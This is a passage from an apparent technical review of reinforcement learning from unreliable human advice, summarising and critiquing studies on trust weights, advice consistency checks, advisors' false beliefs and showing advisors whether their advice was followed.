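The test task is a frozen lake, a grid where the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for falling into a hole. In a small example with a 4 × 4 grid, an advisor in one corner gives a hole the worst rating. Uncertainty grows with distance. The hole is three moves away and the farthest cell six, so uncertainty is 0.5, and the other 0.5 is disbelief:

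advisor: belief 0, disbelief 0.5, uncertainty 0.5

The untrained agent chooses each of four moves with probability 0.25. For the move that leads into the hole, this becomes:

agent: belief 0.25, disbelief 0.75, uncertainty 0

The method combines the two opinions by measuring how far they are compatible and how far they conflict:

- compatible part = agent's belief × advisor's uncertainty = 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125
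- conflict = agent's belief × advisor's disbelief = 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125
- new belief = 0.125 ÷ (1 − 0.125) = 0.143

After the four probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, the agent steps into the hole with probability 0.16 and makes each of the other moves with probability 0.28. It then learns from the environment reward as usual.

If the advisor is completely certain, the compatible part is zero and so is the probability of the move. This is ideal if the cell really is a hole. But if the advisor is wrong and the cell lies on the only path to the goal, an agent that chooses strictly by these probabilities never enters the cell, so it never reaches the goal or learns that the warning was false.

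Several advisors can make this worse. Before scaling, the warning in the example cuts the odds of the move from 1 : 3 to 1 : 6, and each further warning of the same strength halves them again, so ten warnings bring them down to 1 : 3,072. This is reasonable if ten people have each checked the ice themselves, but if they all consulted the same outdated map, the formula counts one error ten times.

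In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, Dagenais and David (2025) varied how certain the advice was, but the advice itself stayed sound and included no false warnings. They repeated the test on a 12 × 12 lake where a fifth of the cells were holes. The table gives the average number of times agents reached the goal in 10,000 attempts, over 30 runs. Agents without advice reached it 698 times.

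| Uncertainty | Program advises on all cells | Program advises on holes and goal | Person advises on 10% of cells | Person advises on 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Every kind of advice brought a statistically significant improvement at uncertainties up to 0.4, but none did at 0.6 or above. Even an average of 5,094 did not differ significantly from 698, which suggests that results varied widely between runs. The 2024 article concluded that even uncertain opinions improve performance, but these tests support that only for low to moderate uncertainty.

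The person in the table was one of the two authors and could see the whole map. The experiments therefore measure the effect of expressing correct advice more or less firmly. Uncertainty protects an agent from bad advice only if advisors are less certain where they are wrong. Basing uncertainty on distance achieves this when mistakes become more common farther away, but an advisor with a false belief about the next cell still gets an uncertainty close to zero.

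### Random mistakes and false beliefs

*Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) simulates two advisors, each of whom gives advice about half the time. One is always accurate, and the other is accurate 90 per cent of the time. The agent stores each piece of advice and can reuse it in similar situations.

Good advice can become bad when an agent reuses it in a different situation. An earlier version of the method sorted situations into clusters. In a household robot task, it divided all possible camera images into just four, so the agent could apply advice for one situation to a quite different one. Liang and Cruz instead train a neural network to summarise the last 16 states as a list of numbers, and the agent looks for stored summaries that closely resemble the current one. If the actions are distinct choices, such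 as left and right, the agent takes a majority vote of the stored advice and reuses the winning action only if a large enough share of the votes agree. For continuous actions, such as torques, it averages the stored actions and checks that they are close together.

Voting, like pooling a careless advisor's orders, works well against random errors. If the agent finds five similar pieces of advice about a choice between left and right, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being correct, the majority is correct 99.1 per cent of the time.

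If the advisor instead has a false belief about 10 per cent of situations, such as how the cart behaves near the end of its track, all five pieces of advice are wrong in those situations. Because the vote is unanimous, this wrong advice passes the consistency check more easily than correct advice with an occasional mistake.

Shaping rewards show the same contrast. If an advisor adds or subtracts 2 points at random each time the robot stands, the average over 100 steps is typically within about 0.2 of zero, which is too small to offset the 1.25 points per step the robot loses by standing. An advisor who believes the task is to stand adds 2 points every time, so the average stays at 2 however long training lasts.

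Errors in random advice average out only if they are drawn afresh each time. If they are fixed for each state and action, the agent meets the same error whenever it returns there. Hu and colleagues included a cart-pole test with shaping rewards distributed at random between −1 and 1. BiPaRS did better than the rival shaping methods but worse than agents without advice. Its best results were about 170 steps in the variable-force variant and 150 in the fixed-force one, compared with about 180 and 170 without advice. Hu and colleagues consider this test no easier than the one with consistently harmful advice, because similar states and actions can carry opposite signals. The two tests are not quite comparable, however, since the random rewards were up to ten times as large as the 0.1 used in the harmful test.

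Consistent errors are therefore not always harder to handle. A learner that checks advice against the environment reward can detect a consistent error and sometimes reverse it, as the negative weights did, but one that compares advice only with other advice cannot detect it.

Whether advice counts as wrong also depends on the standard used to judge it. For Liang and Cruz, the advisor is a neural network trained on the environment reward, and accuracy means how reliably its advice reaches the learner. In one of their tasks, the agent controls a four-legged robot, Ant, but cannot observe the velocity of the robot's torso. The advising network for this task averaged a return of about 1,400 when acting alone, compared with about 3,000 for the network trained with full information. An advisor based on the weaker network still counts as 100 per cent accurate if it passes on that network's choices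 faithfully.

This advisor resembles the people who judged still images of the humanoid, because neither can see how fast the robot is moving. Its poor choices probably recur wherever speed matters, as a person's would. But it was a by-product of the task, and the accuracy setting does not reflect its mistakes. To simulate a mistaken mental model deliberately, a programmer must decide in advance what the advisor gets wrong, as Gong and Zhang did with raters who thought that "up" and "down" were reversed. Finding out which false beliefs people actually bring to a task requires studying people.

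## Experiments with people as advisors

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) gave people different beliefs about an agent's environment and measured how those beliefs changed their advice. In this randomised trial at Arizona State University, 211 people planned routes for Elfie, a cartoon elf who has to cross a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. Everyone had the same goal, but one group read that the ground was firm and the other that it was slippery.

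Elfie lost 1 point for each step and 100 for falling into a hole, and gained 10 for reaching the cookie. For every map, the researchers computed one best policy for firm ground and another for slippery ground, where Elfie slips towards a neighbouring hole one time in three. On slippery ground, a step beside a hole loses about 33 points on average, so a long detour is worth taking, while on firm ground the detour only wastes steps.

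The trial had two stages. Participants first saw pictures of dry grass and of ice, and the researchers assigned each person to one of these landscapes at random. Participants then rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes and on one well away from them, and drew some routes of their own. In the second stage, they read one of the two instructions, which the researchers again chose at random. The text described the ground but did not tell people which route to choose, because the researchers wanted to change beliefs and not merely give orders. After rating the route beside the holes again, participants gave three types of feedback, in random order:

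- In the comparison game, they chose the better of two planned routes.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In the off game, they stopped a plan by placing obstacles, and Elfie's planner found a new route from there.

The researchers scored all three types by how closely a person's routes resembled the best ones for slippery ground and how much they differed from the best ones for firm ground. They then used a mediation analysis to split the instruction's effect into the part that ran through the danger rating and the rest. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

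| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of reading "firm ground" on perceived danger | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Effect of perceived danger on caution in the feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Effect of the instruction through belief | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% confidence interval for the effect through belief | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Remaining direct effect of the instruction | −0.475 | −0.662 |

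The effect through belief is the product of the two numbers above it. In total, reading that the ground was firm moved people's feedback towards the shorter routes by about one standard deviation. The change in danger rating accounted for about 56 per cent of this shift on grass and 33 per cent on ice.

Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the landscapes or between the types of feedback. They conclude that changing the type of feedback, for example from comparisons to corrections, would not remove the problem. The evidence that the effects are equal is weaker than the evidence that they exist. The interval for the difference between landscapes runs from −0.641 to 0.102, so the effect through belief could be much larger on grass.

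The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so we can be confident that the instructions changed the feedback. We can be less sure of the role of belief, because the researchers could not randomly assign the beliefs people formed from the instructions. A cautious person, for example, might both rate slipping as likely and prefer long routes. The ratings and routes from the first stage let the researchers partly adjust for such differences. The remaining direct effect of the instructions is also ambiguous, because some people may have taken "BE CAREFUL" as a hint about which answers the researchers wanted, or a single five-point rating may have missed part of what people believed.

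Of the participants, 97 per cent belonged to the university and 81 per cent were undergraduates, and their average age was 20. The two instructions also differed far more than everyday misconceptions would. Participants never saw Elfie walk, which kept their beliefs stable but gave them no chance to discover a mistake. The trial supports the premise of the courier example, that fear of a safe bridge changes a person's advice. However, the researchers did not train an agent on the feedback, so the trial does not measure how wrong a reward learned from that advice would be.

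### Beliefs about what the agent can do

An advisor who knows the terrain perfectly can still misjudge what the agent can do. For example, a short route along a cliff suits a robot that keeps its footing but not a clumsy one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies people's beliefs about an agent's abilities in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the agent learns from people's comparisons of its behaviour. In the paper's model, people tend to prefer the behaviour with more merit but sometimes make mistakes, following the same exponential rule as the courier's advisor.

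The merit of a stretch of behaviour is the discounted sum of the advantages of its actions. An action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than what the agent would normally do in that state. An earlier model computed advantages for a perfect agent, while Dandekar and colleagues compute them for the agent the advisor imagines.

Suppose a safe action earns nothing, and a risky one leads to a state where the agent either wins or loses 1 point, depending on what it does next. An advisor who expects the agent to win 80 per cent of the time values the risky action at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points and recommends it. If the trained agent wins only 30 per cent of the time, it loses an average of 0.4 points each time it follows the advice. The advisor understands the rules and wants the outcome that is rewarded, but gives bad advice because they overestimate the agent's skill.

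The best belief for an advisor to hold is therefore not always that the agent will act perfectly. Dandekar and colleagues define it as a belief that leads to the best policy training can reach from the available comparisons. If an advisor's estimate of one action's value in one state is off by δ, they prove that the trained policy's return falls short of that best policy's by at most

δ ÷ (1 − γ)

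With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 point can cause a loss of up to 100 points. A tighter limit multiplies this by the discounted share of time the agent spends in the state, so if that share is 2 per cent, the limit is 2 points. Both limits assume that the advisor makes no random mistakes and that the trained policy satisfies every preference.

When an advisor makes several errors, the paper replaces δ with the largest error. This does not work if two of the errors occur in the same state. An advisor who undervalues the best action by 1 point and overvalues another by 1 point may prefer the second action even if it is almost 2 points worse.

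The researchers also ran a simulation on a 7 × 7 grid with a goal and two cliff cells. The agent made a certain share of its moves at random, and a simulated advisor compared routes on the assumption of some share, which could be wrong. The average returns were:

| Advisor assumes | Agent makes no random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random moves | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
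| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

When 30 or 50 per cent of the agent's moves were random, the return was highest if the advisor assumed the correct rate. Assuming no random moves lowered the return by 0.37 points at 30 per cent and by 1.09 at 50 per cent. When 10 per cent of the moves were random, however, an advisor who assumed none did better than one who assumed the correct rate. At 50 per cent, assuming 10 per cent was worse than assuming none, so moving an advisor's belief part of the way towards the truth may make the advice worse.

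The researchers used videos of a simulated self-driving car to test whether people's preferences depend on such beliefs. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car saved time, for example by overtaking a slow vehicle, while the other stayed behind it.

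People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person from each group and ignore ties, the one who saw the crash is more cautious about 65 per cent of the time. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. GPT-4 also rated participants' written comments on the car's skills, and comments from people who had seen the crash scored lower for safety.

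The study recruited 259 people, but only 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers then dropped eight at random to leave 46 in each group. They analysed only answers given with extreme confidence, because they suspected that unsure answers mostly came from people who were not paying attention. They applied both the quality checks and the confidence filter after people had watched the videos, so if a video changed how sure people felt, the groups may have kept different kinds of answers. The confident answers still depended on which video people had seen.

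The researchers recommend showing advisors a representative sample of the agent's current behavior. They warn that a selective sample, such as one that hides failures, could steer people's preferences in the same way.

### One trust weight for the whole task

Outside an experiment, an agent seldom has ratings of what its advisor believes. It has the advice, the environment reward, and perhaps a camera pointed at the advisor. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed a way to use advice that comes as "right" or "wrong" after an action. Their algorithm, Advise, takes one trust weight, C, which is the probability that a label agrees with the optimal policy. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is optimal is

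C^Δ ÷ [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 80 per cent that the action is right, and three give 98 per cent. With C = 0.55, three labels give only 65 per cent. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and below 0.5 each label counts as evidence for its opposite.

The agent multiplies the probabilities from the labels by those from its own experience, then scales the products to add up to 1. Suppose experience gives walking a 60 per cent chance of being the best action, while the labels give standing 80 per cent. The products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for walking and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for standing, so the robot stands 73 per cent of the time. (When only one action per state can be optimal, a slightly longer formula also counts the labels on the other actions.)

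Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the teacher. They scored each method relative to an agent that learned without labels, whose score was 0. When every action received a correct label, Advise scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, compared with 0.58 and 0.16 for the best of the other methods. When only 55 per cent of the labels were correct, Advise did about as well as the agent without labels, while one of the other methods scored −2.87 on Pac-Man.

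The algorithm was also fairly tolerant of a wrong C. When 80 per cent of the labels were correct, setting C to 0.55 lost most of the benefit of the labels, while setting it to 1 sped up learning in these two games. According to the paper, too high a value can lead to a worse final policy, especially when labels are rare.

Advise assumes that the teacher knows the right answer and that noise sometimes corrupts the label. It therefore treats repeated labels as independent evidence, even if they all come from one false belief. With C = 0.8, ten mistaken "right" labels for standing put the odds that standing is right at about a million to one, which the agent's own experience then has to outweigh.

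A single C, like the single weight in Hu and colleagues' cart-pole test, cannot suit a person who is reliable about only part of a task.

### Checking feedback against returns

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020), instead estimated trust separately for each state and action. Their algorithm, REPaIR, records the return at the end of every episode and remembers the best return so far for each action the agent took in each state. If the advisor approves of an action, the trust in that approval is

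(best return with this action − lowest recorded best) ÷ (highest recorded best − lowest recorded best)

For disapproval, the trust is 1 minus this number. REPaIR keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust and ignores the rest.

Suppose the humanoid's recorded bests range from 1,250 to 6,250, and the best episode in which it stood still in a certain state returned 5,000. The trust in an advisor who approves of standing there is (5,000 − 1,250) ÷ (6,250 − 1,250) = 0.75. But if the robot later stands there for a single step and walks at 1 m/s for the other 999, it earns 6,248.75, and the trust rises to almost 1. The rule can detect advice that ruins every episode, but it easily misses advice that lowers the return a little each time.

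The simulated task suited this rule. An agent had to put four objects into one bin and two into another, then end the task. It earned 100 points for ending the task correctly and lost 10 points for ending it at the wrong moment, which could not be undone. The researchers made the feedback wrong in a random share of states. They added REPaIR to policy shaping and to two methods that reduce the influence of feedback over time, TAMER-P and TAMER-W, then compared each combination with the same method alone at ten trust settings.

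When the feedback was correct in 40 per cent of states, policy shaping with REPaIR outperformed policy shaping alone at all ten settings. When the feedback was perfect, checking it with REPaIR made TAMER-P do worse at five settings and TAMER-W at six.

The researchers also had a robot arm learn to grasp a cup, with feedback from a camera. The arm blocked the camera's view of the cup in a quarter of its positions. Policy shaping with REPaIR had the highest average score, but with five runs of each method the differences were not significant (p = 0.44). No person gave feedback in either test.

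Kessler Faulkner and colleagues state that REPaIR requires a correct reward function. With a faulty one, it can reverse good feedback, as BiPaRS can.

### Consistency, returns and hesitation

*Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) extended this approach to recommended actions and tested it with people. Its algorithm, LUNAA, gives each recommended action in each state three scores between 0 and 1.

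Consistency depends on how often the advisor has recommended the action in that state, counting at most the last ten pieces of advice:

consistency = max(0, (share of advice that names this action − 0.5) ÷ 0.5)

An action that the advisor named nine times out of ten scores 0.8, and one they named half the time or less scores 0.

Retrospective optimality applies REPaIR's formula for approval to recommended actions. It compares the best return the agent has obtained after receiving the advice with the other best returns on record.

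The behavioural score treats hesitation as a sign of doubt. For response time, it is

1 − (response time − lower limit) ÷ (upper limit − lower limit)

and the program keeps the result between 0 and 1. It computes a similar score from movements of the face while the person decides, and one version of LUNAA averages the two.

The smallest of the three scores becomes the trust weight, so a single bad score is enough for distrust. LUNAA also has a self-confidence value that rises from 0 to 1 during training and is the same in every state. When an advisor recommends an action, the agent rejects it with probability

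max(1 − trust, self-confidence)

For example, if consistency is 0.8, retrospective optimality 0.9 and the behavioural score 0.5, trust is 0.5. With a self-confidence of 0.2, the agent rejects the advice half the time.

People often stop giving advice after a while, so LUNAA also remembers what they recommended, and gives more weight to advice from a confident advisor. At each step, it does the following:

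1. If the person gives advice, the agent updates its memory and the scores, then accepts or rejects the advice.
2. If the person gives none, the agent looks up the action they have recommended most strongly in this state.
3. It rejects the remembered action with the same probability as above, computed from the trust in that action. Otherwise it takes the action.
4. Whenever it rejects advice, it uses its own learned policy, and it also explores.
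5. It updates its action values from the environment reward, whichever action it took.

One printed equation in the paper swaps the probabilities of following and rejecting remembered advice. The order given here follows the algorithm's listing. Once self-confidence reaches 1, the agent stops following any advice, as in the fading method of Behboudian and colleagues.

The first test used a 4 × 5 grid with a program as the advisor. The agent gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for entering a fire, and lost 1 for any other step. For the first 20 episodes, the program gave correct advice in every state except one. In that state, it either chose at random among the three wrong directions or always recommended "up". The comparison method relied on advice less and less over time, equally in all states.

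When the wrong advice varied, LUNAA using only consistency and returns learned significantly faster than both the comparison method and an agent without advice. This makes sense because each wrong direction comes up only about a third of the time, so its consistency is usually zero.

When the wrong advice was always "up", these two scores failed. LUNAA did no better than the comparison method (p = 0.605), and both learned significantly more slowly than an agent without advice. The advice was perfectly consistent, and low returns can reveal that it is wrong only after the agent has found a better option. An agent that trusts the advice has little reason to look for one. Even then, if the bad advice adds only a two-step detour, the best return after following it falls short of the maximum by about 1 per cent of the range from fire to goal.

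Adding the behavioural score solved the problem, and LUNAA then learned faster than all the other methods. But this score was also simulated. The program assigned a certainty between 0 and 0.2 to wrong advice and between 0.8 and 1 to correct advice, with a 5 per cent chance of mixing them up. The test therefore assumed that advisors hesitate when they are wrong. When half of the wrong advice looked confident, learning was slower than without advice.

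### Sorting by colour when the reward pays for weight

To see whether real advisors hesitate in this way, Scherf and colleagues asked 28 people to help a robot sort objects into boxes. The robot earned 10 points for each correct box and lost 10 for each wrong one. The correct box depended on the object's weight, which the robot could sense only after lifting it. The participants saw blue and orange objects and boxes with blue and orange labels. Nobody told them how to sort, so the set-up led them to sort by colour.

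As the researchers intended, people gave good advice in some states and bad advice in others. They were wrong more often about which box to use than about the general routine of going to an object and grasping it. This is a specification mismatch caused by a false belief about the goal.

The researchers recorded the advice and later replayed it to several learning programs during the first eight episodes of training. LUNAA, using only consistency and returns, learned significantly faster than both the comparison method and an agent without advice. Because the advice was recorded, the people could not react to how each program behaved.

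Consistency helped here even though the advisors had a consistent rule, probably because the robot's state included the weight on its arm and the position of its gripper, but not colour. A person who sorts by colour sends a heavy blue object to one box and a heavy orange object to the other, so the robot receives conflicting recommendations for the same state. If every heavy object had been the colour of the wrong box, the same rule would have produced perfectly consistent advice, and this score would have missed the mistake.

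The score could also be misleading if the advisor were right. Suppose a customer wants the colours kept apart, but the designer mistakenly rewarded sorting by weight. The advice would look just as inconsistent and the returns would be just as low, so LUNAA would learn to ignore the only person who knew what the customer wanted. As in Milli and colleagues' simulations, a sensible order would look like an error because the robot's model was missing a feature.

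People's response times depended on whether they had reason to doubt themselves. In the first round, they did not learn whether the robot had sorted the objects correctly. They chose a box faster than they gave other advice (a median of 1.60 seconds versus 1.81), although they often chose the wrong one. In the second round, they learned the result after each episode and took longer to choose a box than to give other advice.

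In another task, the researchers told people that weight mattered and gave them three boxes labelled light, medium and heavy, but did not tell them the weight limits. Participants first practised on objects filled with feathers or stones. Later they also had to sort unfamiliar objects, such as ones filled with a mixture of the two, and the limits could contradict their intuition. The median response time was 2.56 seconds when choosing a box for an unfamiliar object, 1.17 seconds for a familiar one, and 1.27 seconds for the general routine.

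People therefore hesitated when they knew they might be wrong. The colour-sorters in the first round had no such warning. Dandekar and colleagues kept only confident answers to remove careless ones, but that filter would probably have kept the colour-sorters' mistakes. It would also discard some good advice, because a person can be unsure and still choose the right box.

Even when people hesitated, the score changed little. Averaging response time and facial movement gave a median certainty of 0.90 for unfamiliar objects and 1.0 for familiar ones. At a score of 0.90, a robot rejects one recommendation in ten if nothing else lowers its trust. In the grid test, it would have rejected at least eight in ten of the wrong recommendations that the program marked as uncertain.

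Facial movement contributed little. The researchers excluded seven participants whose beards interfered with the measurement. The other participants' faces moved slightly more when they chose a box for an unfamiliar object, but the behavioural score still counted most of the advice as certain. The researchers call this part a pilot analysis, and they did not test whether the score helped the robot learn from people.

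Hesitant or inconsistent advice is worth checking, but advice can also be confident, consistent and wrong. The agent can detect such mistakes only from their results, so it must sometimes act against the advice to compare outcomes. Satsangi and Behboudian's rule guarantees this comparison because the agent follows its own policy in half the episodes until the advised policy falls behind. LUNAA allows the comparison only when the agent explores, distrusts the advice or grows more confident in itself.

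### Rewards as messages

All these methods need a rule for interpreting feedback. Many programs treat a reward from a person like any other reward, as an evaluation of what the agent has just done. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people also use rewards to guide what a simulated robot does next.

Suppose a kitchen robot pauses in front of a bowl, and its teacher sends a reward to mean "yes, pick it up". The program credits the reward to the pause, so the robot learns to stand in front of the bowl. Thomaz and Breazeal modified their robot to accept guidance as well as rewards, and its learning improved significantly on several measures in a second study with people.

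Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, observed that people change their behaviour as they form a model of how the robot learns. People may therefore mean different things by the same reward early and late in training. Thomaz (2006), in an MIT thesis, reported that people also use positive and negative feedback asymmetrically.

Asymmetric feedback can create a loop that earns reward forever. Suppose a teacher wants a robot to walk five steps to a door, and gives it 1 point for each step forward but takes away half a point for each step back. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, walking straight to the door earns about 4.9 points, after which the episode ends. Stepping forward and back forever earns about 25. If the teacher takes away a full point for each step back, the loop earns only about 0.5, so the robot does better by going to the door.

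The teacher in this example rewards only good steps and penalizes only bad ones. The problem comes from adding up the rewards and penalties, because the teacher meant each one as a comment on a single step.

In experiments published in 2015 and 2019, Ho and colleagues had people train a virtual learner with rewards and punishments. They tested whether people used feedback to communicate which actions were right or to set rewards for the learner to maximise. The feedback fitted the first explanation better. A learner that maximised such feedback could keep repeating a loop of actions whose total reward was positive and never finish the task.

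Even with a program as the teacher, Griffith and colleagues found that agents sometimes got stuck in endless loops when they converted infrequent or incorrect labels into rewards. In Frogger, they had to limit each reward to 1 point to avoid this. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two neighbouring cells until a ghost came near.

Policy shaping avoids this kind of loop because it counts the labels for each action separately and never adds them to the return. If the teacher at the door labels every step forward "right" and every step back "wrong", more labels strengthen the agent's preference for going forward, however mild the criticism is. But the program still has to match each label to the correct action, and it can attach a "right" that the teacher meant as "go on" to a pause.

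## Tests of showing advisors what became of their advice

Advisors usually see how well the trained agent performs, but not whether it followed their advice. This can mislead them when the agent can overrule the advice. For example, a person who recommends a straight back and sees the humanoid robot earn nearly the highest possible return may conclude that the straight back made the difference, even if the robot ignored the advice. Verma and colleagues call the task of preventing this mistake advice-conformance verification. The agent has to show its advisor how far it followed the advice and, if possible, which parts it rejected.

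An advisor can use this information to correct a mistaken belief about the task if the advice was wrong or, if the reward was wrong, to ask for a different one before the robot is put to work.

### Two trees from one tournament

Verma and colleagues' solution is the preference tree, a diagram with the most preferred state at the top. They draw one tree for the advisor's preferences and one for the agent's, so that the advisor can compare them. One example uses four images of the humanoid (upright, slightly bent, crouching and bent double).

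1. A program draws pairs at random. Suppose upright meets crouching, and slightly bent meets bent double.
2. The advisor, who likes a straight back, picks upright from one pair and slightly bent from the other. In the final, they pick upright.
3. The full record of the tournament lists upright three times and slightly bent twice. The program keeps only the highest place of each image. Upright is now at the top, with slightly bent and crouching directly below it, and bent double below slightly bent.
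4. The program converts places into scores from the bottom up. An image with nothing below it scores −1. For any other image, the program takes the score of each image directly below, adds the difference in matches won, and averages the results. Slightly bent scores −1 + 1 = 0. Upright gets 0 + 1 from slightly bent and −1 + 2 from crouching, so its average is 1. (The designer can choose other constants.)
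5. A state outside the tree gets a score that depends on its resemblance to states in the tree. These scores form the shaping reward F, and BiPaRS learns a trust weight z for it during training.
6. To draw the agent's tree, the program replays the tournament with the same first-round pairs. This time the state with the higher shaped reward, R + zF, wins each match.

The last step follows the paper's text. The equation printed beside it compares the tree scores from step 4 instead, which cannot be what the authors meant. Those scores rise by one point for each match won, so the winner of every match in the advisor's tournament also has the higher score. The second tree would always be a copy of the first, whatever the agent had learned. (The equation also swaps the labels for winner and loser.)

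### What the humanoid's trees showed

Verma and colleagues compared three agents. One learned from the environment reward alone, using the standard algorithm PPO. The second also received the good advice, and the third also received the bad advice, which was to stand. With the good advice, the learned weights were roughly the same in every state, and the agent's tree matched the advisor's. With the bad advice, the agent's return still came close to the optimum, but its tree placed bent postures above straight ones. They conclude that the agent had to reject the advice, which could not be seen from the return alone.

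The matching trees under good advice are weak evidence that the agent used the advice. When the advice is good, F equals R, so the shaped reward is (1 + z) × R. This ranks states in the same order as R for any constant weight z above −1, including zero. An agent that ignored the advice would therefore have produced the same pair of matching trees.

The researchers then showed 20 people the two trees from the bad-advice case. All 20 recognised that the trees conveyed different preferences. The researchers also told them that the first tree represented a preference for a straight posture and asked whether the second represented a preference for a bent one. Seventeen (85 per cent) agreed.

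These results show that people can read the diagrams, but the test was easy. It had no comparison group and no pair of matching trees, so a participant who called every pair different would also have been right. The second question was leading. Even setting these problems aside, 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 62 to 97 per cent. The participants also judged trees rather than a robot. Nobody measured whether an advisor who believed their advice had worked would change their mind after seeing the trees, or give different advice next time. The study covered only one simulated robot and one piece of bad advice.

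### Ignored, reversed or partly followed

The agent's tree also does not show what the agent did with the advice. Suppose the crouching and bent-double images show the robot in mid-stride and therefore receive more environment reward than the other two. The table uses invented rewards and the tree scores from the example, with the same weight in every state.

| State | Environment reward | Tree score | Shaped, z = 1 | Shaped, z = 0.5 | Shaped, z = 0 | Shaped, z = −1 |
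|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 5.00 | 1 | 6.00 | 5.50 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Slightly bent | 5.25 | 0 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Crouching | 6.25 | −1 | 5.25 | 5.75 | 6.25 | 7.25 |
| Bent double | 6.00 | −1 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 6.00 | 7.00 |

At full weight, upright wins the tournament and the agent's tree matches the advisor's. At the other three weights, 0.5, 0 and −1, crouching wins and the trees are identical to one another, even though the agent is partly following the advice at 0.5, ignoring it at 0, and being rewarded for doing the opposite at −1.

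The humanoid agent may therefore have reversed the advice rather than merely ignoring it. This is an inference from the formula, since Verma and colleagues report no weights for the bad-advice case. But BiPaRS learned negative weights for harmful advice in the cart-pole tests, and the humanoid's environment reward has no term for posture. If the agent had ignored the advice, bent postures would have ranked higher only because the bent images happened to show movement that was faster or drew smaller penalties. Printing the learned weights next to the trees would help settle the question, which matters most to an advisor who gave the advice for safety.

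A shaped reward can also be a poor guide to the policy's behaviour, because it scores single states while the policy is trained to maximise the total over an episode. A robot whose shaped reward favours a bent back could still walk upright because it falls less often that way. The sampled images may even show states that the trained robot never enters. An advisor who cares about posture would learn more from seeing what share of its walking time the robot spends upright.

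*RewardExplainer* (2026) offers a stricter way to check such explanations for reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. An explanation names a property that supposedly makes one answer score higher than another. The test adds or removes that property and checks whether the score changes as predicted. On one reward model, explanations from a small model trained for this purpose passed in both directions 48.44 per cent of the time, compared with 35.57 per cent for explanations by GPT-4o.

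A similar edit would distinguish the three cases in the table. A programmer could take a state in which the robot is bent, straighten its back without changing its speed, and recompute the shaped reward. If the weight is about the same in both states, the reward rises when the agent partly follows the advice, stays the same when the agent ignores it, and falls when the agent reverses it.

### Showing people what their feedback changed

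Later experiments have measured how people respond when a learning agent reports what it has learned or what it is unsure about. The agents in these experiments did not report advice that they had overruled in favour of the reward.

People readily believe that a robot is learning from them when it is not. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 papers on people teaching robots. In some of the experiments, the robot's behaviour was scripted and its knowledge never changed, but its gaze and responsiveness made it seem to be adapting. Teachers exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing to help it. The review is preliminary by its own account, and this finding rests on three of the papers. *Grounding Insight* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which a teacher watches an agent fail repeatedly and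 concludes that it is making no progress.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people can tell if their feedback helped. Their 280 participants coached an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid with patches of lava. Participants knew how many points each ball, each step and the lava were worth. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent and named a better action wherever they disagreed with it. A program then picked, from a small set of ready-made policies, the one that matched the most of their corrections so far. The researchers warned participants that the new policy could be worse than the old one.

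The groups differed in what they saw next:

- The control group read a notice that the agent had changed, and had to accept the new policy.
- The same-board group watched the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected, and chose one.
- The random-board group did this on a board drawn at random.
- The contrast group did it on a board where the scores of the two policies differed most.

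In the control group, 65 per cent of updates raised the average score over 18 boards, so assuming that feedback helps is reasonable but wrong about a third of the time. When an update did not raise the average score, the contrast group chose correctly in 72.7 per cent of cases and the same-board group in only 42.0 per cent (p = 0.0002). The same-board group, who saw only the familiar board, therefore accepted most of the updates that had not helped.

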